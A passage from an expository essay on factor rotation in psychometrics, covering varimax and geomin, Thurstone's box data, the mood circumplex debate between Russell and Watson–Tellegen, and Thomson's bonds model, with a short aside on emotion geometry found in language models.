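This repeats every 90 degrees, as it should, because a quarter turn only exchanges the two axes and reverses a sign. The maximum lies where 4θ equals the direction of the point (a, b), which programmers write as atan2(b, a). To find a and b, add up four quantities over the tests: A is the sum of u, B the sum of v, C the sum of u² − v², and D the sum of 2uv. The best angle for varimax is then

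θ = ¼ atan2(D − 2AB/n, C − (A² − B²)/n)

The quartimax formula is the same but without the terms that contain A and B, which come from subtracting the mean. *A Direct Solution for Pairwise Rotations in Kaiser's Varimax Method* (Nevels, 1986) gave a direct proof that no other angle in the plane does better.

With more than two factors, the computer works through them in pairs. *R/VARIMAX.R*, a file in the EFAtools package for the statistical language R, follows the procedure in SPSS, a widely used statistics program:

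1. Divide each test's loadings by the square root of its communality.
2. Take the first two factors, compute the best angle, and turn that pair while leaving the others alone.
3. Do the same for every other pair.
4. Compute the criterion, and go through all the pairs again unless it has changed by no more than 0.00001.
5. Multiply the loadings back to their original lengths.

No turn can lower the score, but the procedure may not find the best rotation overall. *Suppressing Permutations or Rigid Planar Rotations* (ten Berge, 1995) showed that some programs stopped too early because they kept skipping certain pairs, and explained how to prevent this. Clarkson and Jennrich tried more modern optimisation techniques, but the original method was faster than their best alternatives, usually by a factor of two or more.

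The computer also changed who rotated factors and how. Browne notes that investigators could now influence the result only by choosing the program. Some people welcomed this as more objective, but it also meant that investigators could no longer use their background knowledge. Many users with little training accepted whatever the program printed, and journal reviewers were reluctant to accept anything but varimax.

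### Opposite answers for the six tests

In the six-test example, a verbal test with original loadings of 0.7 and 0.4 has u = 0.49 − 0.16 = 0.33 and v = 0.56, and a number test has u = −0.33 and v = 0.56. The sums are A = 0, B = 3.36, C = −1.23 and D = 0.

For quartimax, the best angle is ¼ atan2(0, −1.23), a quarter of 180 degrees. Turning the axes by this 45 degrees produces the general factor and the contrast between verbal and number tests. For varimax, the second argument becomes −1.23 + 3.36²/6 = 0.65, which is positive, so the best angle is zero and the axes stay at the two group factors, verbal and numerical ability.

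| | Two group factors | General factor and contrast | First axis through the verbal tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal test | 0.7, 0.4 | 0.78, 0.21 | 0.81, 0 |
| Number test | 0.4, 0.7 | 0.78, −0.21 | 0.69, 0.41 |
| Quartimax, Q | 1.59 | 2.21 | 2.05 |
| Raw varimax, V | 0.054 | 0 | 0.014 |

All six tests have the same communality, so normal varimax gives the same answer as raw varimax. Of all the orthogonal rotations, the one that gives the group factors has the highest varimax score and the lowest quartimax score, while the one that gives the general factor has the lowest varimax score and the highest quartimax score.

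All the rotations in the table reproduce the correlations exactly. If one psychologist uses quartimax and reports a general ability, and another uses varimax and reports two separate abilities, they have learned nothing different about the students. They give different answers to the question that divided Spearman and Thurstone because they chose different criteria before looking at the data.

Clarkson and Jennrich describe a family of criteria, called orthomax, that multiply the varimax penalty by a number γ. Quartimax has γ = 0 and varimax has γ = 1, with no gap between them that would make either the natural choice. Clarkson and Jennrich also prove that this family includes every orthogonal criterion that is a quadratic function of the squared loadings, without linear or constant terms, and treats all tests alike and all factors alike. In the example, the criterion selects the general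 factor if γ is below about 0.65 and the group factors if it is above. At the crossover, all rotations score the same. Crawford and Ferguson proposed another value of γ, chosen to give rows and columns equal weight, but with only two factors it is the same as varimax. They concluded that probably no one criterion is ideal for all problems.

The data do have some influence on quartimax. For two equally large groups of tests with equal communalities, it gives a general factor only if the groups are less than 45 degrees apart, so that oblique factors through them would correlate above 0.71. In the example they correlate at 0.86. Varimax gives two group factors however close the groups are. If verbal and number tests correlated at 0.64 with each other and at 0.65 among themselves, almost anyone would say that the six tests measure one thing. Varimax would still give the verbal tests loadings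 of 0.62 and 0.52 on the two factors, and the number tests loadings of 0.52 and 0.62. The formula penalises a general factor whether or not general ability exists, so the absence of such a factor after a varimax rotation is no evidence against general ability.

Simplicity does not decide between quartimax and varimax either. According to Hubert and Heiser (2016), Kaiser returned to quartimax in 1974 and used it to build an index of how simple a finished solution is. The index is zero if each test loads equally on all factors and one if each test loads on a single factor. With the communalities fixed, it increases with Q, so the general factor would score as the simpler description of the six tests, although varimax would not select it.

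None of this touches Rohe and Zeng's defence of varimax, which relies on the pattern of the individual scores and not on the correlations.

### Kaiser's appeal to invariance

Factorial invariance gave Kaiser a better argument for varimax than simplicity did. This was his term for a test's loadings staying the same from one battery to another. Thurstone had hoped that simple structure would achieve this, and Kaiser made it the ultimate criterion for a rotation method.

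He proved that normal varimax has this property when the tests form two pure clusters, like the verbal and number tests here. In a pure cluster, all the tests have loadings in the same proportion. The proof depends on the equal weighting. Kaiser recalled in 1978 that Saunders had suggested the normalisation, and said it was crucial because it gave subjectively better results and made the theorem possible (quoted in slides by Kiers, 2016).

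To see how it works, add three more verbal tests like the first three. After normalisation, all the verbal tests have the same squared loading on a given factor, and so do all the number tests. Each column then contains only two different values, and if a share p of the tests is verbal, the column's variance is

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two values)²

Increasing the number of verbal tests from three to six changes p(1 − p) from 1/4 to 2/9. This multiplies the score of every rotation by the same amount, so the best angle does not change. The verbal tests keep their loadings of 0.7 and 0.4, and the number tests keep theirs of 0.4 and 0.7. Quartimax turns its axes by almost 8 degrees towards the larger group, which changes the loadings of the number tests from 0.78 and −0.21 to 0.74 and −0.32.

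Kiers accepts the proof but thinks it shows much less than Kaiser suggested. The proof does not extend beyond two factors. With three clusters, a column contains three different values, and its variance depends on the differences between each pair of values, weighted by the sizes of the two clusters involved. Adding tests to one cluster changes some of these weights more than others, so the best rotation can change.

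The result also holds for any other criterion based on the variances of the columns, because it depends only on the columns containing two values. According to the commentary in Psychometrika, it would hold even if we minimised varimax instead of maximising it. For the six tests, the minimum is the general factor, on an axis halfway between the two clusters, and it stays there however many verbal tests we add. A follower of Spearman could therefore use Kaiser's theorem to defend a general factor just as well as a follower of Thurstone could use it to defend two group factors.

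Kaiser also tried his method on real data, adding tests one by one, and found that the loadings stayed quite stable on factors with enough tests. One data set cannot establish a general property, but later work gives him some support. Testa (2021), in *Factorial Invariance and Orthogonal Rotation*, compared eleven orthogonal methods against two conditions for invariance. Five, including varimax, met both, and only varimax also met Kaiser's original condition. This is a good reason to choose varimax over the other ten for comparing loadings across studies with different tests, but not to think that the abilities it finds are the real ones, since the minimised version passes Kaiser's two-cluster test with the opposite axes.

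## Thurstone's boxes: rotation where the true dimensions are known

Nobody can check a rotated verbal factor against verbal ability itself, because tests are the only way to measure the ability. Thurstone therefore tried his method on boxes, whose dimensions are known. He computed many measures from the height, length and width of each box, then factor-analysed the correlations among these measures as if he did not know their source. If simple structure is a sound rule, rotating to it should recover the three dimensions.

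### Two sets of boxes

Thurstone invented the first set and published it in 1940. It has 20 boxes and 20 measures, which R Documentation's *Factor Pattern and Factor Correlations for Thurstone's 20 hypothetical box attributes* lists. Each box has a height h, length l and width w. Nine measures, such as h², log h and the exponential of h, depend on one dimension. Another nine, such as hl, 2h + 2l and √(h² + l²), depend on two. The last two, the volume hlw and the diagonal √(h² + l² + w²), depend on all three. Each of the three factors matched one dimension after rotation to simple structure, but none did before.

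The second set, from his 1947 book, is harder and has become the standard test. It has 30 boxes and 26 measures. Only three measures, h, l and w, depend on a single dimension. Twenty-one depend on two, including h²l, hl² and ratios such as h/l, and two depend on all three. R Documentation's *R matrix for Thurstone's 26 hypothetical box attributes* quotes Thurstone's statement that his laboratory measured thirty actual boxes, though Browne calls these boxes hypothetical too. Thurstone published only the correlations, rounded to two decimal places, and because of the rounding, no actual set of boxes could produce the table exactly.

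Thurstone rotated the factors by hand, using graphs, and got the dimensions back. Browne later came very close to his result with a formula called geomin. These are some of the loadings from Browne's version:

| Measure | Height factor | Length factor | Width factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| h | 0.99 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| hl | 0.64 | 0.64 | −0.01 |
| h²l | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.01 |
| hl² | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.03 |
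| h/l | 0.75 | −0.83 | 0.01 |
| hlw | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.47 |

The full table should contain 27 zeros, one wherever a measure leaves out a dimension, and the loadings in those places all lie between −0.03 and 0.06.

The factor model treats each measure as a weighted sum of factors, but most of these measures multiply or divide the dimensions. Thurstone wanted to show that the model still works as an approximation. Making a box 1% taller increases h²l by about 2%, while making it 1% longer increases h²l by 1%. If height and length vary by similar percentages, h²l should load about twice as heavily on height as on length, which is roughly what the table shows.

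But Thurstone knew that the true factors were the boxes' three dimensions when he rotated the axes. A rotation formula does not use such knowledge, for example that the fourth column of numbers is a product of two others.

### Criteria for oblique axes

Real boxes that are tall also tend to be long and wide. In Browne's solution, the correlations between the three factors range from 0.21 to 0.28, so a good criterion for the boxes should allow oblique axes.

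Oblique rotation by computer was slow to arrive. Early programs optimised an intermediate table instead of the loadings, and the factors tended to collapse, meaning that their correlations climbed towards one as the program ran. Promax, published in 1964, gets round this by finding an orthogonal rotation first, using it to set a target, and then turning oblique axes towards the target. Two years later Jennrich and Sampson found how to optimise the oblique loadings directly. Their method, direct quartimin, minimises Carroll's sum of products within each row,

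Σᵢ Σᵣ﹤ₛ λᵢᵣ² λᵢₛ²

which is zero when each measure loads on only one factor.

The Crawford–Ferguson family adds the corresponding sum for the columns, which takes products for every pair of measures on the same factor:

(1 − κ) × row complexity + κ × column complexity

With κ = 0, this is quartimin. It gives the same rotation as varimax when κ is one divided by the number of measures and the axes are at right angles. The factors do not collapse under any member of the family.

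Geomin, which Yates proposed in 1987, revives the formula that Thurstone had failed to get working in 1935. For k factors, Browne's version minimises

Σᵢ [ Πᵣ (λᵢᵣ² + ε) ]^(1/k)

Here Π is the product of all the terms in a row, and ε is a small number such as 0.01. Without ε, a single zero loading would make the product zero, whatever the other loadings in the row were.

A measure like hl has two large loadings and one zero. Geomin gives such a row a small penalty because of the zero, but quartimin penalizes it for the two large loadings. Thurstone's first rule required only one zero per row, so geomin is closer to what he intended.

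### Which criteria find the dimensions

Browne ran each criterion 100 times on the 26-measure data, starting each time from a different random position of the axes.

| Criterion | Axes | Different solutions | Runs that found the dimensions | Was the best-scoring solution correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quartimax | Right angles | 1 | 0% | No |
| Varimax | Right angles | 1 | 0% | No |
| Geomin | Right angles | 4 | 27% | No |
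| Direct quartimin | Oblique | 1 | 0% | No |
| Crawford–Ferguson varimax | Oblique | Unclear | 6% | No |
| Geomin | Oblique | 4 | 16% | Yes |

The 6% figure for oblique varimax is doubtful because the program stopped those runs before they converged. Infomax and minimum entropy, two criteria based on information theory, found the true dimensions from some starting points, but a wrong solution always scored better.

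The wrong answers are far from the correct one. Hattori, Zhang and Preacher (2017), in *Multiple Local Solutions and Geomin Rotation*, compared the correct geomin factors with those from oblique varimax, using a coefficient that equals 1 when two columns of loadings are proportional. The coefficients were 0.64, 0.67 and 0.65, and a common guideline calls anything below 0.68 "terrible".

Browne blames the number of measures that depend on several dimensions, not the nonlinear formulas, and points out that other people have built linear data sets that cause the same problem. An idealised version of the 26 measures supports him. It assumes that the three dimensions are uncorrelated, with the same average and the same small spread, and that every measure is an exact weighted sum of them. The measure hl then loads 0.71 on height, 0.71 on length and zero on width. The true axes can be compared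 with a rival set that has one axis for each pair of dimensions. The first of these has weights of 2/3 on height, 2/3 on length and −1/3 on width, and the other two follow the same pattern.

| | Height, length, width | One axis per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Quartimax (higher is better) | 15.25 | 16.14 |
| Varimax (higher is better) | 0.253 | 0.287 |
| Geomin, ε = 0.01 (lower is better) | 3.61 | 4.52 |

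Nine of the measures are products, sums or diagonals of two dimensions, and each loads 0.94 on one of the rival axes. Only three measures lie on the true axes. Quartimax and varimax favor large loadings, so the rival axes score better on both, even though h, a true dimension, loads 0.67, 0.67 and −0.33 on them. Geomin ranks the true dimensions first because most of the zero loadings become nonzero on the rival axes.

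*Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (Fukasaku, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that if some orthogonal rotation makes every measure load on a single factor, then varimax, quartimax and related criteria reach their maximum at that rotation. It also proves that Thurstone's looser kind of simple structure has no such guarantee. A better search would therefore not fix varimax's failure on the boxes, where all 100 of Browne's runs reached the same wrong answer.

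### One criterion, several answers

A rotation program makes small turns that lower the criterion and stops when no small turn lowers it further. The result is a local optimum, and a different rotation may give a lower value. The rotation with the lowest value of all is the global optimum. An analyst can't tell from one run whether the program has found it, so analysts usually run the program many times from random starts and compare the results.

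With ε at 0.01, Hattori and colleagues also found four geomin solutions for the boxes. The best scored 3.28 and matched the dimensions. The next two scored 3.817 and 3.820, and the last 4.036. The second-best solution describes quite different factors from the best one. Runs ended in local solutions more often than in the best one. The number of solutions the analyst has to choose from depends heavily on ε, a constant that Browne added as a technical adjustment to the formula. There were four solutions at 0.02, eight at 0.001 and seventeen at 0.0001.

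The recommended 100 starts seem about right for ε = 0.01. For a four-factor model of 24 psychological tests with ε = 0.001, 30 starts found 6 solutions, 100 found 9, and 1,000 found 31. The number of solutions varies just as widely between other criteria on a single data set. Bernaards's *Assessing Local Minima in Factor Rotation* uses 14 questions about climate-friendly shopping. All 200 runs of oblimin, a family that includes direct quartimin, reached the same solution. With simplimax, which makes a chosen number of the smallest loadings as small as possible, only 81 of the 200 runs converged. Those 81 runs found 16 solutions, and only 2.5% of the 81 reached the best one.

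The solution with the best score is not always the right one, even for the boxes. In Browne's runs, only oblique geomin had its correct solution at the global optimum. Sampling error adds to the problem. Hattori and colleagues simulated samples from a model based on the boxes and looked for the pattern that scored best in the population. With 100 cases and moderately noisy measures, that pattern was only a local solution in the sample 9.3% of the time, so keeping only the best-scoring solution would have discarded it.

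*Local Minima and Factor Rotations in Exploratory Factor Analysis* (2023) gives a more useful rule for choosing among solutions. The study covered 16,000 simulated data sets and more than 57 million rotations with five methods, including varimax. All five had local optima under some conditions, and geomin had the most. When a method gave several solutions, the one with the most near-zero loadings was typically closer to the truth than the one with the best score. The rule uses a formula to find candidate solutions, then chooses among them by Thurstone's count of zeros. It should work less well if the true loadings contain few zeros.

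Random starts may also miss good rotations. Fukasaku and colleagues used computer algebra to find every stationary point of a criterion, meaning every rotation from which a very small turn leaves the score almost unchanged. In their simulations with nine measures and three factors, some stationary points had more near-zero loadings than the global optimum, especially for varimax. Some of these were saddle points rather than local optima, so the score improved in some directions and worsened in others, and a program that always moves towards a better score would almost never stop there.

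### Rewarding exact zeros

Varimax, quartimin and geomin are smooth functions, so their values barely change when a zero loading becomes a small one. Raising a loading from 0 to 0.05, for example, increases its fourth power by about 0.000006. A tiny improvement elsewhere in the table is enough to outweigh that change, so the rotated table ends up with many small loadings where the true one has zeros.

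Liu, Wallin and colleagues (2022), in *Rotation to Sparse Loadings using $L^p$ Losses and Related Inference Problems*, minimise

Σᵢ Σᵣ |λᵢᵣ|^p, with p greater than 0 and at most 1

When p = 1, this is the L1 criterion, the sum of the absolute loadings, which Jennrich had already studied in 2004 and 2006. Moving a loading from 0 to 0.05 adds 0.05 to the total when p = 1 and 0.22 when p = 0.5. In the idealised box battery, the L1 total is 35.7 for the height, length and width axes and 37.7 for the axes through the pairs, so L1 correctly ranks the first set of axes above the second.

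A smaller p can recover the true loadings when L1 does not. Liu and colleagues give an example with seven measures and two uncorrelated factors, in which four measures load on one factor and three load on both. The true loadings have the lowest total when p = 0.5, but when p = 1 a different rotation with fewer zeros has a lower total. A larger sample would not help, because the example already uses the true loadings as input.

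The search is harder with p = 0.5, though, because the surface has many local minima, even close to the right answer. Liu and colleagues usually got similar results with L1 and smaller values of p, so they advise starting with L1 and using something like 0.5 as a check. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the rotated loadings approach the true ones as the sample grows. One condition is that the true loadings minimise the criterion, which is an assumption about how the measurements came about that the correlations cannot confirm.

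### Plasmodes

The psychologist Raymond Cattell called data sets with a known structure "plasmodes". He used them to support his scree test, which chooses the number of factors from a plot of how much variance each explains. Thurstone's trapezoids, with their four known lengths, would also count as plasmodes. Interpretability researchers similarly use synthetic activations to test sparse autoencoders.

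Browne discovered that one plasmode is not enough to judge a method. Cureton and Mulaik had designed weights for varimax that reduce the influence of measures likely to depend on several factors, which are identified from their loadings on the first principal component. With these weights, every criterion Browne tried on the boxes recovered the dimensions, and for a while the rotation problem seemed to him solved.

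He then built a data set of twelve measures and three uncorrelated factors. Ten measures load on one factor each, at 0.7 to 0.9, and the other two load on two factors at 0.1. Ordinary varimax recovers this table almost perfectly. The Cureton–Mulaik system gives the ten strong measures a weight of zero, so the two weak ones determine the axes, and four measures of the first factor load 0.52 on all three factors. This problem largely disappears if the factors correlate at 0.3. An analyst would need to know roughly what the answer looked like before deciding whether to use the weights. Browne concluded that human judgment seems unavoidable, and that any solution chosen this way needs checking on new data.

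Real test batteries are often easier to rotate than the boxes. When Browne rotated the 24 psychological tests, most criteria gave similar results, and about two thirds of the tests each loaded mainly on one factor. But Yates suspected that researchers choose such tests partly because the available programs handle them well. If so, agreement between programs is partly a result of how researchers put batteries together, which makes it weaker evidence about the mind.

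The boxes are also unusually well suited to rotation in other ways. They have exactly three causes, each can be changed without changing the others, and there is almost no measurement error. Most of the measures leave out a dimension because Thurstone wrote the formulas that way. His success shows that simple structure can recover causes of this kind, but it gives no reason to think that abilities or moods are such causes. Rotation will produce a table of factors for them whether or not they are.

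Even for objects with known dimensions, the result of rotation depends on the list of measures. For flat rectangles, we keep only the nine measures in the second set that use height and length alone. Under the same idealised assumptions as before, the true axes produce two zero loadings, one for h and one for l. Turning the axes by 45 degrees makes them size, which hl measures, and shape, which h/l measures. This produces five zeros, and the turned axes score better on both varimax and L1. In the full set of box measures, any measure that combines only height and length, such as hl, has a zero loading on width, and zeros of this sort lead rotation to the true axes. Rectangles have no such zeros, so a psychologist following Thurstone's rules would report that they differ in size and shape rather than height and length.

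## Mood ratings: two rival pairs of axes for the same data

Psychologists who study mood ask people how well words such as "happy", "tense" and "sleepy" describe how they feel, and then factor-analyse the answers. By the late 1980s many agreed that two broad dimensions account for most of what the ratings share, but they disagreed about which axes to use. James Russell describes a mood by how pleasant it is and how aroused the person feels. David Watson and Auke Tellegen describe it by positive affect, which runs from drowsy and dull to excited and enthusiastic, and negative affect, which runs from calm and relaxed to distressed and nervous. The two pairs of axes lie in the same plane, about 45 degrees apart.

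### Russell's circle

In *A Circumplex Model of Affect*, Russell (1980) proposed that mood words form a circle, with similar moods side by side and opposite moods across from each other. Pleasure is at 0 degrees, excitement at 45, arousal at 90, distress at 135, misery at 180, depression at 225, sleepiness at 270 and contentment at 315.

He tested this on 28 words, at first asking people only about the words and not about their own feelings. One group of 36 students sorted the words into the eight categories above. Another 34 sorted them into piles by similarity, and other people rated each word for pleasure and arousal. The three maps were nearly identical, each accounting for 94 or 95 per cent of the variance in the others. On the map from the eight categories, happy was at 8 degrees, excited at 49, tense at 93, miserable at 189 and sleepy at 272.

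Russell then analysed 343 students' ratings of their own moods. Two principal components accounted for 45.8 per cent of the variance, and the words again formed a rough circle. When he kept five components and applied varimax, the first contrasted happy with sad, much like his own pleasantness axis. But the second contrasted tense with relaxed, which is closer to Watson and Tellegen's negative affect.

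He concluded that mood words lack simple structure, because they spread around the edge of the plane instead of gathering near the axes. He pointed out that rotating his axes by 45 degrees would give one axis from depression to excitement and another from contentment to distress. He called the two descriptions "complementary, not contradictory".

### Why an even circle has no best axes

Suppose there is one word for each of Russell's eight moods, and two factors explain each word completely. Each word's loadings are then the cosine and sine of its angle.

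| Word | Pleasantness, arousal | Positive affect, negative affect |
|---|---|---|
| Pleased | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 |
| Excited | 0.71, 0.71 | 1, 0 |
| Aroused | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 |
| Distressed | −0.71, 0.71 | 0, 1 |
| Miserable | −1, 0 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Depressed | −0.71, −0.71 | −1, 0 |
| Sleepy | 0, −1 | −0.71, −0.71 |
| Content | 0.71, −0.71 | 0, −1 |

Both solutions contain the same pairs of loadings, assigned to different words. In each, four words load on only one factor and four load equally on both, so a criterion that uses only the loadings must score the two solutions equally.

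Varimax does not favour any of the positions in between either. The four sums in the formula for its best angle are all zero for these words, so every rotation scores the same. A count of exact zeros would favour axes that pass through words over axes that pass between them, but this difference disappears as more words fill the circle evenly. Thurstone said that this kind of plot leaves one unconvinced wherever the axes go. But the circle shows only words, so the pattern of people's scores might still favour one pair of axes.

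### Positive and negative affect

Watson and Tellegen published their model in 1985, after using varimax to reanalyse earlier studies of mood. Meyer and Shack report in *Structural Convergence of Mood and Personality* (1989) that the same two factors appeared with different word lists and rating formats. These factors accounted for half to three quarters of the common variance, and a third factor typically added less than 10 per cent.

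Watson and Tellegen argued that Russell's axes appear in the same data if the analyst leaves the factors unrotated. The first unrotated factor follows the direction in which the ratings vary most, which is usually pleasantness. Varimax tends to turn the axes away from that direction, as it did with the six mental tests.

Meyer and Shack asked 231 students to rate themselves on the 38 words in Watson and Tellegen's diagram, and dropped three words that gave odd results, including "quiescent" and "placid". Varimax rotation produced a positive and a negative factor whose loadings correlated at 0.95 or above with those from two earlier studies. This is strong evidence that the result is repeatable, but much weaker evidence for the choice of axes, because all these studies applied a similar rotation to similar words.

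The words also did not form an even circle, and only about half fell in the 45-degree sector where the diagram put them. Sleepy, sluggish, drowsy and dull, which should have marked low positive affect, fell among the words for unpleasantness or high negative affect.

### How the choice of words moves the axes

Meyer and Shack observe that a true circle would need the same number of words in every sector, and the position of the axes would then be entirely arbitrary. Uneven numbers can force a rotation into a particular position. Their own list had six words each for high positive affect, high negative affect, pleasantness and unpleasantness, but only three for high arousal and two for low arousal.

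If each of the 35 words sat exactly in the middle of its intended sector, normal varimax would put the axes within five degrees of Watson and Tellegen's. Adding four words about being alert or inactive would move the axes to within two degrees of Russell's, even though the people and their moods would be the same.

The choice of words also affects whether positive and negative moods seem to be opposites. Barrett and Russell (1998), in *Independence and Bipolarity in the Structure of Current Affect*, write x for pleasantness and y for activation, their term for arousal. A positive scale built from words like "elated" measures x + y, and a negative scale built from words like "tense" measures −x + y. If x and y have the same variance, these scales have a correlation of exactly zero, because the covariance is

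Cov(x + y, −x + y) = Var(y) − Var(x)

If the positive scale used words like "serene" instead, it would measure x − y and correlate −1 with the same negative scale. A researcher could therefore report that positive and negative feelings are independent or perfect opposites, without any change in how people feel.

Barrett and Russell tested this on 225 students and then on another 316. They wrote pleasant and unpleasant scales with similar levels of activation and used several question formats to correct for measurement error. The corrected correlation was −0.93 in both groups, so pleasant and unpleasant moods are very nearly opposites. This does not refute Watson and Tellegen, because their positive and negative affect are not opposites in this sense, and much of the disagreement came from the names of the axes.

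In the larger group, Russell's axes, pleasantness and activation, were closer to uncorrelated (0.14) than the two axes at 45 degrees to them (−0.48). But by the formula above, we should expect a correlation of −0.48 if pleasantness had nearly three times the variance of activation. That ratio depends on who fills in the questionnaire and when. Russell had already noted that correlations between moods reflect how often each mood occurs as well as what the words mean.

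### The exchange of 1999

Watson, Wiese and colleagues defended the two-factor model in *The Two General Activation Systems of Affect* (1999), but argued that the circle does not fit the data closely. They found that its dimensions are not entirely independent and that only pleasantness is completely bipolar, meaning that its two ends are full opposites. They also renamed their axes Positive Activation and Negative Activation, which made it clearer that a contented person could score low on both.

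*The Structure of Current Affect* (Barrett and Russell, 1999) reviewed the dispute and concluded that two dimensions are enough and that the rival models describe the same structure with different axes. *On the Psychometric Principles of Affect* (1999) argued that the correlation between two moods depends on the angle between them when moods are arranged in a circle. Its reanalysis of two data sets found pairs of moods with the same valence, or pleasantness, that correlated only weakly, and pairs with opposite valence that correlated substantially.

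In 2006 Rafaeli and Revelle described a model shared by researchers on both sides, with two axes at right angles and mood words spread uniformly around a circle. If that model is right, the ratings cannot determine which axes to use. If Watson is right that the words depart from a circle, a rotation criterion has some clusters to use in choosing axes, but someone would still have to show that the clusters come from people's moods and not from the vocabulary.

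### Evidence from personality

Meyer and Shack compared the dispute to mapmakers working without a compass, and they looked to personality for a reference direction. The psychologist Hans Eysenck had described personality by extraversion, which includes being sociable and lively, and neuroticism, a tendency towards worry and distress. When Meyer and Shack analysed mood and personality together, extraversion shared a factor with positive affect, and neuroticism shared one with negative affect. They took this as support for both pairs of axes.

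We can use their published correlations for a check they did not report. We rotate the mood axes and the personality axes together by 45 degrees, by adding and subtracting the standardised scores.

| | Original axes | Both sets turned by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| One matching pair | Extraversion with positive affect, 0.66 | Extraversion plus neuroticism with arousal, 0.56 |
| The other matching pair | Neuroticism with negative affect, 0.63 | Neuroticism minus extraversion with unpleasantness, 0.71 |
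| Pairs that should not match | −0.22 and −0.17 | −0.04 and 0.01 |

After rotation, the axes match each other about as well as they did before, and the correlations that should be zero are closer to zero. The study therefore gives good evidence that mood and personality share a plane, but it doesn't establish where the axes in that plane should go. We would first need a reason to prefer Eysenck's axes before using personality to choose the axes for mood.

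Jeffrey Gray, another British psychologist, thought Eysenck's axes should be rotated by 45 degrees. One of Gray's axes, anxiety, runs from stable extraverts to neurotic introverts, and the other, impulsivity, runs from stable introverts to neurotic extraverts. He proposed that one brain system responds to signals of punishment and is reactive in anxious people, while another responds to signals of reward and is reactive in impulsive people. Drugs that reduce anxiety weaken animals' responses to threatened punishment, and Gray took this as evidence that they act on the punishment system. In a person, such a drug should move them along the anxiety axis, reducing neuroticism and increasing extraversion together.

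This argument is better than one from simplicity because it concerns what happens when someone changes a suspected cause. If one treatment changed only anxiety and another changed only impulsivity, that would be good reason to treat them as separate causes. A single drug's effect is weaker evidence, because the drug could act on both of Eysenck's causes at once and still move people along Gray's diagonal.

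### Physiology and moods over time

Both sides of the mood dispute also have a biological account. Watson and colleagues link positive activation to a system for approaching rewards and negative activation to one for withdrawing from threats. Supporters of Russell's axes have proposed one neural system for valence and another for arousal. Either account could be true, and brain activity that correlates with one axis would not rule out the other pair, because any direction in the plane also correlates with nearby directions. Measurements of the body are only indirect evidence about Russell's arousal axis because, as Barrett and Russell point out, people rate how activated they feel, which need not match their heart rate or other bodily changes.

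Wilt, Funkhouser and Revelle (2011) followed the same people over time, sampling their moods by text message. They were following up an earlier finding about energetic arousal and tense arousal, which are closely related to positive and negative affect. In some people the two rise and fall together, while in others one rises as the other falls. This counts against assuming that the two are independent in everyone.

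This evidence does not clearly favor Russell's axes, however. By the covariance formula, energy and tension correlate positively in a person whose arousal varies more than her pleasantness, and negatively in a person whose pleasantness varies more. Russell's axes describe this difference between people with two variances and the other pair describes it with a correlation, but both descriptions fit the same mood diaries.

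The outside evidence so far supports the plane much better than either pair of axes. Meyer and Shack preferred Watson and Tellegen's pair but accepted that the other pair is easier to use for some purposes, such as studying people whose emotions are unusually intense.

### Circles in network activations

Several language models also represent the seven days of the week on a rough circle. If the days are evenly spaced, varimax gives every pair of axes in that plane the same score. Studies that look for valence and arousal in language models get axes that depend on the method. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, applied PCA to activation vectors for 171 emotion words in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the 45 words with human ratings, the first component correlated at 0.81 with pleasure and the second at 0.66 with arousal.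 Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, found correlations of 0.72 and 0.67 in Google's Gemma 2 27B, but the second component no longer matched arousal when PCA used only those 45 words. *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures* (2025) mapped sparse autoencoder features in three dimensions with the help of emotion labels. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, rotated a map of emotions to match human valence and arousal ratings, and found a V shape instead of a circle. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found a rough circle. They used regression to find the directions that best predicted a model's own valence and arousal ratings of 27 emotions, then made the two directions perpendicular. If they had asked the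 model to rate positive and negative affect instead, the same procedure would probably have produced Watson and Tellegen's axes.

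## Thomson's bonds: a general factor without a general cause

Spearman's model has only one factor, so there are no axes to rotate, but readers can still misinterpret the factor. Godfrey Thomson, a British psychologist, showed that one factor may account for every correlation in a table even if no single cause affects all the tests.

### Thomson's dice

Spearman believed that only a general ability could produce a hierarchy, a table of correlations whose columns are proportional. If tests shared only narrower abilities, he argued, they would form separate blocks, with high correlations inside each block and low ones elsewhere. Thomson (1916) noticed in *A Hierarchy Without a General Factor* that this argument assumes the narrower abilities do not overlap. One ability might help with tests a, b and c, and another with tests c, d and e, so that test c depends on both.

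He made his case with dice, to keep psychological controversy out of it. The total of one set of dice is a boy's score on one test. For the next test, some of the dice stay on the table and count again, while new dice replace the rest. The correlation between the two scores is then

r = shared dice / √(dice in the first test × dice in the second)

In Thomson's design, test d used 20 dice and test e used 21. They shared five dice, so their correlation is 5 / √(20 × 21) = 0.244.

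The whole design had ten tests and 145 dice, 109 of which counted in only one test. The other 36 counted in several tests but never in more than five, so nothing in the design resembled a general ability. Thomson compared the correlations with those from a rival design, in which the same 19 dice counted in all ten tests. The two sets of correlations differed by only 0.016 on average, and he estimated that an experimenter would need more than a thousand people to tell which design had produced the scores.

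He and his students then threw the 145 dice 36 times, once for each boy in an imaginary class, and applied Spearman's criterion to the totals. In a perfect hierarchy, the columns of the correlation table correlate with one another at 1. The dice gave an average of 1.04 after Spearman's correction for sampling error, and 1.01 by a stricter formula, though only four pairs of columns met his standard for inclusion. Someone who didn't know where the numbers came from would have counted them as evidence for g. Researchers make the same kind of check when they compare network features with random baselines.

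Thomson wrote that, as far as the mathematics went, the existence of general ability was "an entirely open question". Spearman objected that the result was prearranged. The objection was reasonable, since Thomson had chosen the overlaps by hand. His dice experiment proves that a hierarchy can arise without a general factor, but it doesn't show that overlapping abilities would be likely to produce a hierarchy.

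### Drawing the bonds at random

In his later sampling theory, Thomson made the overlaps random. He supposed that a mind contains N small elements, which he called bonds. He did not specify what they were, but suggested that performance might depend on inherited genes, pieces of information, practised skills and little habits of thought. In the simplest version, the bonds vary from person to person independently and with equal variance. Each test draws on a random fraction p of the bonds, and the score is their sum.

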